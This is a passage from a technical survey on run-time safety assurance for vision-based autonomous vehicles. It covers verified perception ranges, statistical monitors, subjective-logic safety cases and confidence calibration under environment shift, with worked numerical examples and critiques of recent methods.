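| α | The ranges miss the original system | The engineers choose it before building the model |
| β | A run fails although the system is within the ranges | The model checker calculates its upper limit |
| γ | The new system is outside the ranges | The engineers calculate it from the new data |

Suppose γ = 0.10 and β = 0.05. The lower bound on the chance of a safe run is then

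P(safe) ≥ (1 − γ)(1 − β) = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

This is the earlier lower-bound argument, except that the proof guarantees a 95% chance of safety within the ranges instead of certainty.

If 1,000 cars enter the same new environment, there is a 90% chance that the expected number of failures is at most 50, and a 10% chance that the proof doesn't apply to any of them. The single figure of 0.855 doesn't show this split, and it doesn't mean that up to 14.5% of the cars will fail. An operator should therefore try a few cars before sending the rest.

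α drops out of the guarantee for the new environment, because the new system can lie within the ranges even if the original one didn't. It still has an indirect effect. A smaller α makes the ranges wider, which raises the confidence that the new system fits but lowers the guaranteed chance of safety.

Wide ranges suit engineers who have little data from the new environment. In the two-image example, widening the range to 0.60–0.95 lowers the guaranteed chance of safety from 0.91 to 0.84. But with 16 correct readings out of 20, it raises the confidence from 75% to 96%, so the overall bound rises from 0.68 to 0.81. With 160 correct readings out of 200, the narrow range gives the better overall bound, 0.91 compared with 0.84.

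### Why a test for change answers a different question

A hypothesis test measures how unlikely the new data would be if nothing had changed, whereas the posterior gives the probability that the system is still within the verified ranges. Either can indicate a problem when the other does not.

Suppose the network reads 8,000 of 10,000 images correctly in the original environment and 7,800 of 10,000 in the new one. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.0005, so the environment has almost certainly changed. But the change doesn't affect the guarantee, because 0.78 is well within the range from 0.70 to 0.90 and the posterior confidence is practically 100%.

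Now suppose the engineers have only five new images, and the network reads three correctly. If the true rate were still 0.80, a result this bad or worse would occur 26% of the time, so the test finds no significant change. That doesn't show that the guarantee holds, and the posterior confidence is only 24%.

Engineers can also test whether the rate has left the range, instead of whether it has changed at all. This resolves the first disagreement but not the second, because a test with little data rarely rejects anything.

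### The waypoint task

The first case study is a simulation without a camera. An agent starts at (0, 0) and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting the walls at 12. It has access to its own position, but its estimates of the waypoint's position contain random noise that shrinks as the agent approaches. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each.

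With α = 0.05, the guaranteed chance of success was 0.69 from (0, 0) and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5), so β was 0.31 and 0.16. To simulate new environments, they added a constant bias to the estimates and collected 1,000 runs for each. Biases from 2.45 to 3.00 units gave the following results, of which the table shows a selection:

| Bias | Successful runs | 1 − γ (median over tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| None (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
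| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 2.80 | 9.2% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The separation is perfect, but these are easy cases. The tiles are 0.5 units wide, so even the smallest bias tested moved the estimates by about five tiles. Peper and colleagues left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because they could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model. An engineer would most need the method for these moderate changes, where the system still succeeds most of the time.

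Counting successful runs would also have given a stronger guarantee in the unshifted environment. All 1,000 runs in each dataset succeeded, which shows with 99% confidence that the success rate is at least 99.5%. The model's bound from the same starting point was 69%, before any allowance for γ. The model is more useful when full runs are dangerous or scarce, because engineers can photograph a road from many positions without letting the car drive itself. It also covers starting positions that nobody has tried.

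The bound also depends heavily on tile size. It was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide, 0.067 at 0.8, 0.695 at 0.75 and 0.9998 at 0.5. The last figure conflicts with the 0.69 to 0.84 that the paper reports elsewhere for the same tile size and α. The paper describes the training noise both as a fixed variance of 0.5 and as a range from 0.5 to 4.0, which may explain the difference. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the exact values of β deserve little weight.

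### The vision-based mountain car

In the second case study, the car has to reach position 0.45 within 200 steps. Peper and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images. The resulting model has about 23,000 transitions and took five minutes to build.

The paper reports a guaranteed chance of success of 0.9991 from two starting states, so β is 0.0009. The car starts at position 0.2 with a velocity of 0.07, the highest possible, in the first state, and at 0.3 with a velocity of 0.06 in the second. In both, it is close to the goal and already moving fast towards it. By the benchmark's standard equations, it arrives in four steps from the first state and three from the second even if the controller pushes backwards the whole way, so the camera hardly matters. The paper gives no bound for the hard part of the task, a start at rest in the valley.

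The validation used 50 runs with the same image noise as the training data. The paper reports 1 − γ only in a graph against α. As expected, a smaller α raised the confidence and lowered the guaranteed chance of success. No test applied the method to the mountain car in a changed environment, so all the evidence that the method can detect a change comes from the waypoint task, which has no images.

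Sample images suggest what such a test might find. With the car at position −0.46, the network's error was 0.01 without noise, 0.25 at the training noise level of 0.1, 0.46 at a noise level of 0.25 and 0.58 at 0.5. An error of 0.25 is large on a track 1.8 units long, so the network is unreliable even at the training noise level. The model represents errors of up to 0.5, so it doesn't cover the error of 0.58.

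The method will be difficult to scale to systems with more state variables. This car has two, but a system with six, each split into 30 divisions, would have 729 million tiles, each needing its own images. Peper and colleagues' group, the TEA Lab at the University of Florida, calls the abstraction "quite complex". Peper and colleagues expect that larger tiles in unimportant regions, and statistical models that share data between neighbouring states, would help.

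### Checking the model while the car drives

Peper and colleagues validate the model offline, using runs in which they know the car's true position. A car on the road would need to get its position another way. It could use GPS, or work out where it was a few seconds ago from later, clearer images. Any error in that position would put some readings in the wrong tile.

A single run also provides too little data. A car that passes through 50 tiles may get only one or two readings in each, so it has to pool evidence from tiles where the network behaves similarly. The method would also count near-identical consecutive images as separate evidence.

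Conditions can also change during a drive, but the posterior is calculated as if they were constant. Suppose the network reads 800 of 1,000 images correctly in clear weather, then only 4 of the next 20 in fog. The posterior is now Beta(805, 217), which still gives more than 99.99% confidence that the rate is between 0.70 and 0.90, although the current rate is probably near 0.2. The car would have to give old readings less weight, which leaves it with less data for estimating the rate.

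Two studies from 2026 address parts of this problem. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that checks during operation whether the environment is still within a model's ranges. Like the martingale in the out-of-distribution detector for camera images, the test repeatedly multiplies a running total that starts at 1. Each multiplier is the payoff of a bet against the model, and it averages at most 1 under every model in the ranges. The test raises an alarm when the total, called the wealth, reaches 1/α, where α is now the accepted chance of a false alarm.

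In their example, an agent moves along a row of cells, and the model puts its chance of moving in the intended direction between 0.65 and 0.85. A wind then raises the chance to 0.95 for moves to the right. A bet on moves to the right pays 1.1 if the agent succeeds and 0.4 if it fails. Under the model, the average payoff is at most

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

In the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 = 0.045 per step. With α = 0.05, the wealth has to reach 20, which takes about 67 steps if the agent always moves right.

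The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole run, however long it lasts and however often the car checks. This follows from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that such a wealth ever reaches a given level. Ordinary tests lack this guarantee because each extra check adds to their chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses the same inequality to monitor another kind of safety proof.

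Kurečka and colleagues also show how much it helps to pool data across cells. In a version with 13 cells and an agent that usually moves left, a test that learned the probabilities separately for each cell and direction took about 2,100 steps to raise an alarm. A test that used the agent's coordinates took about 350 steps, because it could learn that the wind blew the same way everywhere. Peper and colleagues' tile-by-tile counts resemble the slower test.

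The test can raise an alarm, but it doesn't report a confidence level, and the absence of an alarm means little at first. The bet above multiplies the stake by at most 1.1 per step, so no alarm is possible in the first 31 steps. The test also needs to observe whatever the model predicts. The theory covers models that predict only sensor readings, so a car could check whether its position estimates form a plausible sequence. However, a network that places the car slightly too far to the right in every image might pass that check.

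Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, address the problem that the true state is hidden. They too calculate Clopper–Pearson intervals for a network's outputs in each state. At run time, their program tracks all the beliefs about the true state that fit the intervals and the readings so far. It blocks an action unless it is sufficiently likely to be safe under all those beliefs. They tested this on four simulated tasks, including a version of the taxiing task. The version of the program with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster one based on sampling lacks that guarantee.

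Scarbro and Mangal distinguish changes in the aircraft's positions from changes in the network's error rates. A new controller may take the aircraft to different positions, but the intervals remain valid because the error rates at each position stay the same. Darkness changes those rates. The intervals allow for some change, but the guarantee holds only while the true rates stay inside them, and the program doesn't check this. In heavy fog, it would keep approving actions based on the old intervals unless a separate monitor detected the change.

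## A road-object detector: updating the safety argument from field data

A car on a single drive collects too little data to estimate its network's error rate in every kind of weather and light. A fleet can collect enough over several months, and the manufacturer can use the data to revise the safety argument it wrote before selling the first car. The manufacturer is then monitoring its confidence in a claim about every car that runs the same software. If that confidence falls, it retrains the network or stops the cars from driving in fog, rather than triggering an emergency stop.

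### The safety case after deployment

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, the top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians. It might rest on two subclaims, that the detector finds pedestrians early enough and that the brakes then stop the car in time. Test results would support each subclaim. A closed-loop proof can also serve as evidence, and its assumptions then become further claims that need support.

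Regulators now expect such a document to stay accurate after the car goes on sale. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case, which the law firm Sidley called the "center of gravity" of the draft. Manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026).

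Researchers had already looked for ways to use such reports to update the argument. Asaadi and colleagues treated their run-time confidence for the taxiing aircraft as one part of a "dynamic assurance case" that also includes the written argument and a model of the safety barriers. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai use safety measurements to revise the estimate of operational risk, with illustrative numbers for an aviation system. Two methods from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany instead use subjective logic to update the confidence in individual claims about a detector.

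### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic splits an opinion about a claim into three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it,

b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is a fixed weight, usually 2 for a yes-or-no claim. With no observations, u is 1. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability assigned to the claim before any data arrive, usually 0.5. The expected probability gives the claim its share of the uncertain part:

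E = b + a × u

If a detector finds 8 of 10 pedestrians, belief is 8/12 = 0.67, disbelief and uncertainty are both 0.17, and E is 0.75. If it finds 800 of 1,000, uncertainty falls to 0.002 and E rises to 0.80.

Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. With the usual values of a and W, this is Beta(1 + r, 1 + s), the same posterior that Peper and colleagues used for a car in a new environment. Subjective logic therefore extracts no more information from the counts, but it expresses the shortage of data as a separate number and supplies rules for combining opinions across an argument. However, u depends only on the number of observations, not on whether they are correct, independent or relevant.

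### One guarantee for each combination of conditions

A detector's average performance over all journeys is a poor guide to its performance in fog. ReSonAte dealt with this by making the collision rate depend on the weather and the camera's faults. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) do something similar for one claim about one component. They divide the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to operate) into situations, such as "rain, night" or "clear, daytime", and keep a separate opinion on the claim for each.

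An overall figure weights each situation by how often it occurs:

E(overall) = Σ P(situation) × E(claim in that situation)

The car's situation may be uncertain, so CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the car assigns 80% probability to fog and 20% to clear air when the detector misses a pedestrian, CUBICS counts 0.8 of a miss for fog and 0.2 for clear air.

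This sharing rule has a weakness. Suppose the detector finds 25% of pedestrians in fog and 65% in clear air. The weather sensor is perfectly calibrated, and half the time it puts the chance of fog at 0.8, the other half at 0.2. The detector then finds 33% of pedestrians when the sensor favours fog and 57% when it favours clear air. Under the sharing rule, the estimate for fog settles at

0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.378

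More data shrinks the uncertainty towards zero but leaves the estimate at 0.378 instead of 0.25. The estimate for clear air settles at 0.522 instead of 0.65. These errors can be corrected because the two observed rates and the sensor's probabilities determine the true rates. A full Bayesian update would do this by treating the miss itself as evidence of fog.

None of the published experiments tests the sharing rule. The main experiment assigns each observation to a single situation. So does a synthetic test with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, in which the program was always given the true situation. After 5,000 simulated cycles of that test, the program's estimates had converged on the true failure rates, and its opinions for rare situations were still wide, as they should be.

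### Finding people in fog

For that experiment, Herd and colleagues trained YOLOv12, a standard object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They tested it on the 10,000 validation images, which stand in for fleet data. Each person in an image counts as one observation, which is a hit if the detector finds the person and a miss otherwise. The detector's recall is the share of hits.

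| Conditions | Hits | Misses | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The last row has 22 observations and W = 2, so the denominator is 24. Belief is 5/24 = 0.208, disbelief is 17/24 = 0.708 and uncertainty is 2/24 = 0.083, so E is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.250. Under the corresponding distribution, Beta(6, 18), recall has a 95% probability of being between about 0.10 and 0.44.

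There is little doubt that the detector performs badly in fog. Even with just 22 observations, there is only about a 0.5% chance that its recall in these conditions is one half or more. Herd and colleagues understate the problem by classifying this case as one where recall looks adequate but the data are too few. Their advice to test more or keep the car out of fog is still sensible, and more testing would show how bad the detector is.

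That conclusion assumes 22 independent observations. Several people can appear in one image, and if the detector misses a distant group in the mist, that one failure counts as several misses. The true uncertainty is then greater than 0.083. All misses also count equally, whether the person is half hidden in the distance or right in front of the car.

Expected recall also differs from confidence in a safety claim. Expected recall is how often the detector is expected to succeed, while confidence is how likely it is to meet its target. Suppose the safety case requires a recall of at least 0.5. In clear daytime conditions, expected recall is 0.650, but confidence that the requirement holds is practically 100%. In fog at dawn or dusk, expected recall is 0.250 and confidence is 0.5%. An engineer who put 0.650 into the safety case as the probability that the claim is true would be confusing the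 two quantities.

For the smallest samples, E depends mostly on the prior. The data contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Uncertainty is then 2/3, and E is 1/3 with a base rate of 0.5. E would be 0.07 with a base rate of 0.1 and 0.60 with a base rate of 0.9. For the 22 people in fog, E would be 0.217 and 0.283 with the same two base rates.

Weighting the recall in each situation by that situation's frequency in the data gives an overall recall of 0.653, the same as the pooled figure. Weighting is more useful than pooling when a fleet meets a different mix of situations. If 60% of the people a fleet encounters appear in clear daytime conditions, 30% on rainy nights and 10% in fog at dawn or dusk, expected recall is 0.589.

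The weighted opinion also has about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled one, and its Beta distribution has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.3. Herd and colleagues call the wider distribution calibrated, but they don't test whether ranges from such distributions contain the true recall as often as they should.

Defining situations more finely would make the guarantees more specific but leave fewer observations for each situation. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the test. Herd and colleagues suggest sharing data between related situations. They also point out that CUBICS never discounts old observations, so its confidence may be out of date if the detector has changed. They add that it can't cover situations nobody has defined.

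### Mislabelled conditions

If the software that identifies the weather makes mistakes, some sightings from clear days can end up in the record for fog. Herd and colleagues simulated such mistakes by moving up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations. The estimate for snowy nights, which already had plenty of data, rose moderately, while the estimate for fog at dawn rose visibly after only a few mistakes.

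They also report that uncertainty increases as the wrong evidence accumulates, and conclude that mislabelling doesn't lead to false precision. Their formula for u implies the opposite, because every added observation reduces it. The published counts give these results for fog:

| Clear-day evidence filed under fog | Expected recall in fog | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.506 | 0.030 |
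| 5% | 0.610 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.629 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.646 | 0.001 |

When 1% of sightings are mislabelled, the estimate for the most dangerous condition doubles and looks better supported. At 3%, fog appears safer than a rainy night, although Herd and colleagues report that the order of the risks stayed the same. The hardest case for CUBICS is therefore a rare condition that resembles a common one, and engineers would need to check the few records behind its estimate by hand.

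### Slow gains and prompt penalties

CUBICS adds each observation as one more count, but Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, want a failure on the road to have a much larger effect. Their method uses safety performance indicators, which come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case, so crossing the threshold counts against that claim. Lagging indicators, such as accident counts, record harm that has already happened, while leading indicators, such as a rise in low-confidence classifications, are meant to warn earlier.

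The example is a detector for the traffic cones around roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.66%. During simulated drives, the indicator checks each camera frame. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, the monitor converts the counts of good frames and violations into an opinion.

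The update first adds the new evidence to the old opinion about the claim, much as Bayesian updating would. It then moves some of the claim's belief into disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the new window, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, had developed this kind of penalty for defeaters, which are challenges to a claim in a safety case.

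Suppose a claim starts with 90 observations in favour and 8 against, so E is 0.91. A clean window raises it to 0.918. A window with three violations has a disbelief of 3/12 = 0.25. Adding the counts alone would lower E from 0.91 to 0.891, but if the penalty removes a quarter of the belief, E falls to 0.67. E then needs 30 clean windows to return to 0.91, compared with three without the penalty.

Herd and Heinemann ran the method in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them from the camera. Belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. In a drive without violations, belief grew and uncertainty shrank. A short night drive left considerable uncertainty because it produced few frames. These runs show that the rule behaves as designed, but they don't test whether the resulting confidence is right.

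The indicator has two gaps. A frame with no cones in range counts as a success, so confidence in the cone detector grows on an empty road. And a detector that misses 40% of the cones in every frame never crosses the threshold, so confidence in its performance would keep rising even though its recall had dropped from 96% to 60%. The first step of the update allows this because it adds a count of good frames to a count of detected cones, although the two measure different things.

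### Can the result still be read as a probability?

Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that their rule departs from Bayesian updating to respond quickly to violations. The output still lies between 0 and 1, and every opinion still corresponds to a Beta distribution, but these properties don't make the output the probability of anything in particular.

If every window from now on has one violation and nine good frames, ordinary counting for the same claim gives E = 0.90 after 100 windows. With a proportional penalty, E is 0.09 and continues towards zero as more windows arrive. A value near zero is reasonable if the claim is that violations never happen, but badly wrong if the claim is that 90% of frames are good.

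The order of events also affects the result. A clean window followed by the one with three violations gives 0.68, while the reverse order gives 0.70. Bayesian updating for a constant failure rate gives 0.90 in either order. Giving recent failures more weight can be justified if the detector may have changed, but a Bayesian would then model how the detector changes and derive the weights from that model.

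The number is therefore better treated as a warning score. It can trigger a review, and Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop persists. It should not be used in a calculation that requires a probability, such as the switching rule for the taxiing aircraft or a product of several confidences. Engineers could calibrate the score against outcomes, as Ruchkin and colleagues did with their monitors, but they would need many cases where they knew whether the claim was true.

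Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) raise a broader objection in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They define confidence in a safety case as an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, which measured frequencies can inform but not replace. Assessors first resolve every serious challenge to the argument and check its logic, and only then quantify their confidence in the argument that remains. They consider opinion-based methods ill-suited to this because those methods judge an argument's soundness and strength at the same time. On this view, a detector that misses half the cones gives engineers a reason to reopen the argument and find out why, instead of only lowering the confidence score.

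Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding up doubts as a general method for safety cases, because the resulting confidence in the top claim is always very low.

### A verified robot and a self-parking car

Two frameworks from 2025 connect run-time confidence to a safety case in other ways. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* starts from formal proofs, as CoCo does. Its example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a second. The researchers verified a model of the robot's control logic and calculated the probability of events such as entering a forbidden zone. They also built a tool that rewrites part of the safety case whenever the probabilistic requirements or results change.

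The framework would attach a confidence monitor to individual claims in the safety case. If confidence in any claims fell below a limit such as 0.95, those claims would reopen and engineers would look for new evidence, starting with the claims that are easiest to re-verify or most critical to safety. But the monitors don't exist yet and the robot has no learned components; the paper leaves both to future work.

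Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) present a working program for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They begin with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its causes in a fault tree. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network and add measures of how well the training data cover the relevant scenes, how much the detector's output varies when parts of it are randomly switched off, and how thorough the tests were. While the car drives, the network calculates a confidence value from the current weather, light and speed.

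Experts choose the initial probabilities in the network, and engineers can later refine them with simulation data. The program ran in the CARLA simulator while the weather changed, but the paper reports no figures for accuracy or calibration. The limits the program learned from simulated drives also need review. One rule puts a car with stronger headlights outside its permitted conditions when the sun is low, but not a car with weaker headlights. This looks like an artefact of the simulated data.

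A generic network can also hide a missing hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from another method, where a system is considered safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.01%, that method's confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Their own method multiplies by the confidence in the list, which would give about 0.009%, though they would reject such an argument before calculating anything.

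| Method | What the researchers tested | What remains untested or unbuilt |
|---|---|---|
| CUBICS | Separate estimates for each situation, on labelled images | Sharing observations when conditions are uncertain; several components together; data from a fleet |
| Herd and Heinemann | The update rule, in a few simulated drives | Calibration; real roads; windows that depend on each other |
| *Towards Continuous Assurance* | Proofs and automatic rewriting before deployment | Confidence monitors; learned components |
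| Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance | A working demonstration in simulation | Accuracy and calibration of the confidence |

### Scoring a detector without the right answers

Counting a miss requires ground truth, which here means knowing that there was a person or a cone to find. Ground truth came from image labels in the BDD100K experiment and from the simulator in the cone experiment, as Herd and Heinemann acknowledge, but a car on the road has neither source.

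Both papers suggest running a detector in shadow mode, where it processes real images but doesn't influence the car. This makes it safe to collect the detector's outputs but doesn't show which are wrong. People can label a sample of the recordings afterwards. That is fast enough for CUBICS, which updates a safety case over weeks or months, but too slow for a penalty after ten frames. Labellers may also overlook a pedestrian who is barely visible in the fog.

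Another sensor could supply the answers immediately, but its mistakes would distort the count. Suppose 100 people are standing in the fog and the camera's detector finds 25 of them. A laser scanner picks up 90% of those 25 but only half of the other 75, because fog affects both sensors. Counting only the people the scanner sees gives an average of 22.5 hits and 37.5 misses, a recall of 0.375 instead of 0.25. The count leaves out everyone both sensors miss, and collecting more data of the same kind would only make the wrong figure look more certain.

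## Why a calibrated confidence can fail in a new environment

Engineers calibrate a confidence with data from one set of conditions, and the vehicle then uses it in others. Ruchkin and colleagues treat each run's starting state, dynamics and sensor behaviour as a random draw from one fixed, unknown distribution, and define all their calibration errors relative to it. If an underwater vehicle moves from a clear lake to a tidal estuary, its runs come from a different distribution, so the calibration errors measured in the lake may no longer apply.

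### The same evidence where violations are more common

Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated in an environment where the assumption A holds half the time, and some set of sensor readings y makes it output 0.8. Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(A | y) / P(not A | y) = [P(y | A) / P(y | not A)] × [P(A) / P(not A)]

The left side is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the prior odds on the far right are 1, so the readings are four times as likely when the assumption holds as when it does not.

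When the vehicle moves to a place where the assumption holds one time in five, the prior odds are 1/4. If the readings are still four times as likely when the assumption holds as when it fails, the posterior odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the correct confidence is 0.5. The monitor still outputs 0.8 because its output depends only on the readings.

| Output of a monitor calibrated where A holds 50% of the time | Correct value where A holds 80% of the time | 20% | 5% |
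|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The order of the outputs doesn't change, so the area under the curve (AUC) stays the same. A team that checks only the AUC in the new environment would miss the problem.

If engineers know how often the assumption holds in the new environment, they can correct the monitor's confidence by multiplying its odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old prior odds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes an equivalent reweighting of the calibration data for this case, which statisticians call label shift.

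The correction fails if the readings become less informative. Suppose in murky water they are only 1.5 times as likely when the assumption holds as when it is violated. The correct confidence is then 0.6 where the assumption holds half the time and 0.27 where it holds a fifth of the time. Knowing the new frequency of violations would not show that the readings had become less informative.

Some changes in the environment leave a monitor calibrated. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive the exact condition under which a classifier stays calibrated when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.8 for both sunny and overcast images, and the assumption holds in 90% of the sunny ones and 70% of the overcast ones. The monitor is calibrated if the two kinds are equally common. If 90% of the images are overcast, the assumption holds in only 72% of all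 images, but the monitor still outputs 0.8. If the assumption held in 80% of each kind, the monitor would stay calibrated for any mix of the two.

### A small car in the dark

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration degrades under dataset shift even where accuracy partly holds up, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that most of the field nonetheless kept testing new calibration methods on data from the same source as the calibration set.

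In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network on a small physical car, guided by camera around an indoor track about 20 metres long. The network takes one camera image and estimates the probability that the car will be safely near the centreline up to 50 steps later. They trained it on normal laps, then tested it with four problems absent from all the training data: darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and delayed or frozen images.

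The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over prediction horizons. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the offset, so it divides the log-odds by a constant T. The density-aware method also adjusts the confidence based on how close an image is to the known data.

| Calibration | Darkness | Blur | Disturbed commands | Delay | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
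| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Platt scaling | 0.311 | 0.172 | 0.192 | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| Density-aware | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Mao and colleagues | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

Platt scaling, the method that CoCo uses, left the confidence wrong by 22 percentage points on average. Mao and colleagues did better by raising the temperature T when the camera images become hard to reconstruct, a sign of unfamiliar input that out-of-distribution detectors also use. If T rises from 1 to 4, for example, a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.63. They also average the network's predictions over each image and eight slightly altered copies of it. They fitted the adjustment to artificial distortions such as fog and pixelation, and it also worked on the four real problems.

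This is the best evidence so far that a confidence can adapt to conditions nobody calibrated it for, but it has limits. The ECE was 0.121 even on normal laps. Raising T also pulls every confidence towards 0.5, which suits a test where 43% to 71% of the frames were safe. A confidence near 0.5 would make the car far too cautious if 99% of the frames were safe, and would be far too high if 10% were.

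Calibration also cannot restore information that the images no longer contain. The network's average AUC for predicting safety fell from 0.944 on normal laps to 0.676 in darkness. In darkness, the AUC for predictions 50 steps ahead was 0.547, close to guessing.

The pattern also appears in object detection for driving. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the usual calibration methods became little better than no calibration when the sensor data were corrupted. Density-aware versions of these methods did better on the corrupted data, and also when the researchers calibrated a detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

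### When two environments look the same

A wet road and a road covered in black ice can look identical to a camera. Suppose a safety proof assumes the vehicle has enough grip to stop within 20 metres, which is true on the wet road but false on the ice. A monitor that relies only on the camera receives the same input on both roads, so it must give the same confidence c. That confidence is too low by 1 − c on the wet road and too high by c on the ice, so the larger error is at least 0.5.

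The readings are equally likely whether or not the road is icy, so by Bayes' rule the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If one such road in 100 is icy, the correct confidence that the road is free of ice is 0.99. On a mountain pass where one in five is icy, it is 0.8. Peper and colleagues also start from a prior when they validate a model in a new environment, but their new data gradually override it, which even a million more images would not do here.

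Near-identical environments are almost as hard to tell apart as identical ones. Total variation distance measures how much two environments differ, as the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. No monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.1 and a monitor raises false alarms 5% of the time, it detects at most 15% of violations.

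A badly designed monitor can lose information that the sensors provide. Kurečka and colleagues show this for monitors that score each outcome only by the probability the model gave it. In their example, an agent moves along a windy row of cells, and the model expects it to move as intended 75% of the time. The wind raises this to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. An agent that moves equally often in both directions still succeeds 75% of the time overall, so these scores don't reveal the wind, but a monitor that also records the direction can detect it.

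If the sensors provide no such information, the vehicle needs a new kind of observation, which a car could get by tapping its brakes. Suppose a wheel slips in 90% of taps on ice and 5% of taps on a wet road. On the mountain pass, a tap without a slip raises the confidence in the grip assumption from 0.8 to 0.97, and a slip lowers it to 0.18. If no safe test exists, engineers can calculate the confidence for a range of plausible priors and use the lowest result.

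### Three divided by the number of trials

If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and it limits how high a confidence anyone can check. Even if the assumption had held in all 194 runs of the underwater experiment, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 1.5%, so the data could not have confirmed any confidence above about 0.985. Confirming the stopping threshold of 0.994 in the taxiing example would require 500 independent cases at that confidence level without a violation.

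Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate much lower failure rates. A common target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, published this argument about software in 1993, and it applies equally to neural networks.

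The best-known estimate for cars comes from the RAND Corporation and appears in *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019). It is based on a death rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The last column assumes 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the test has to show with 95% confidence | Miles | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 13 |
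| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 500 |

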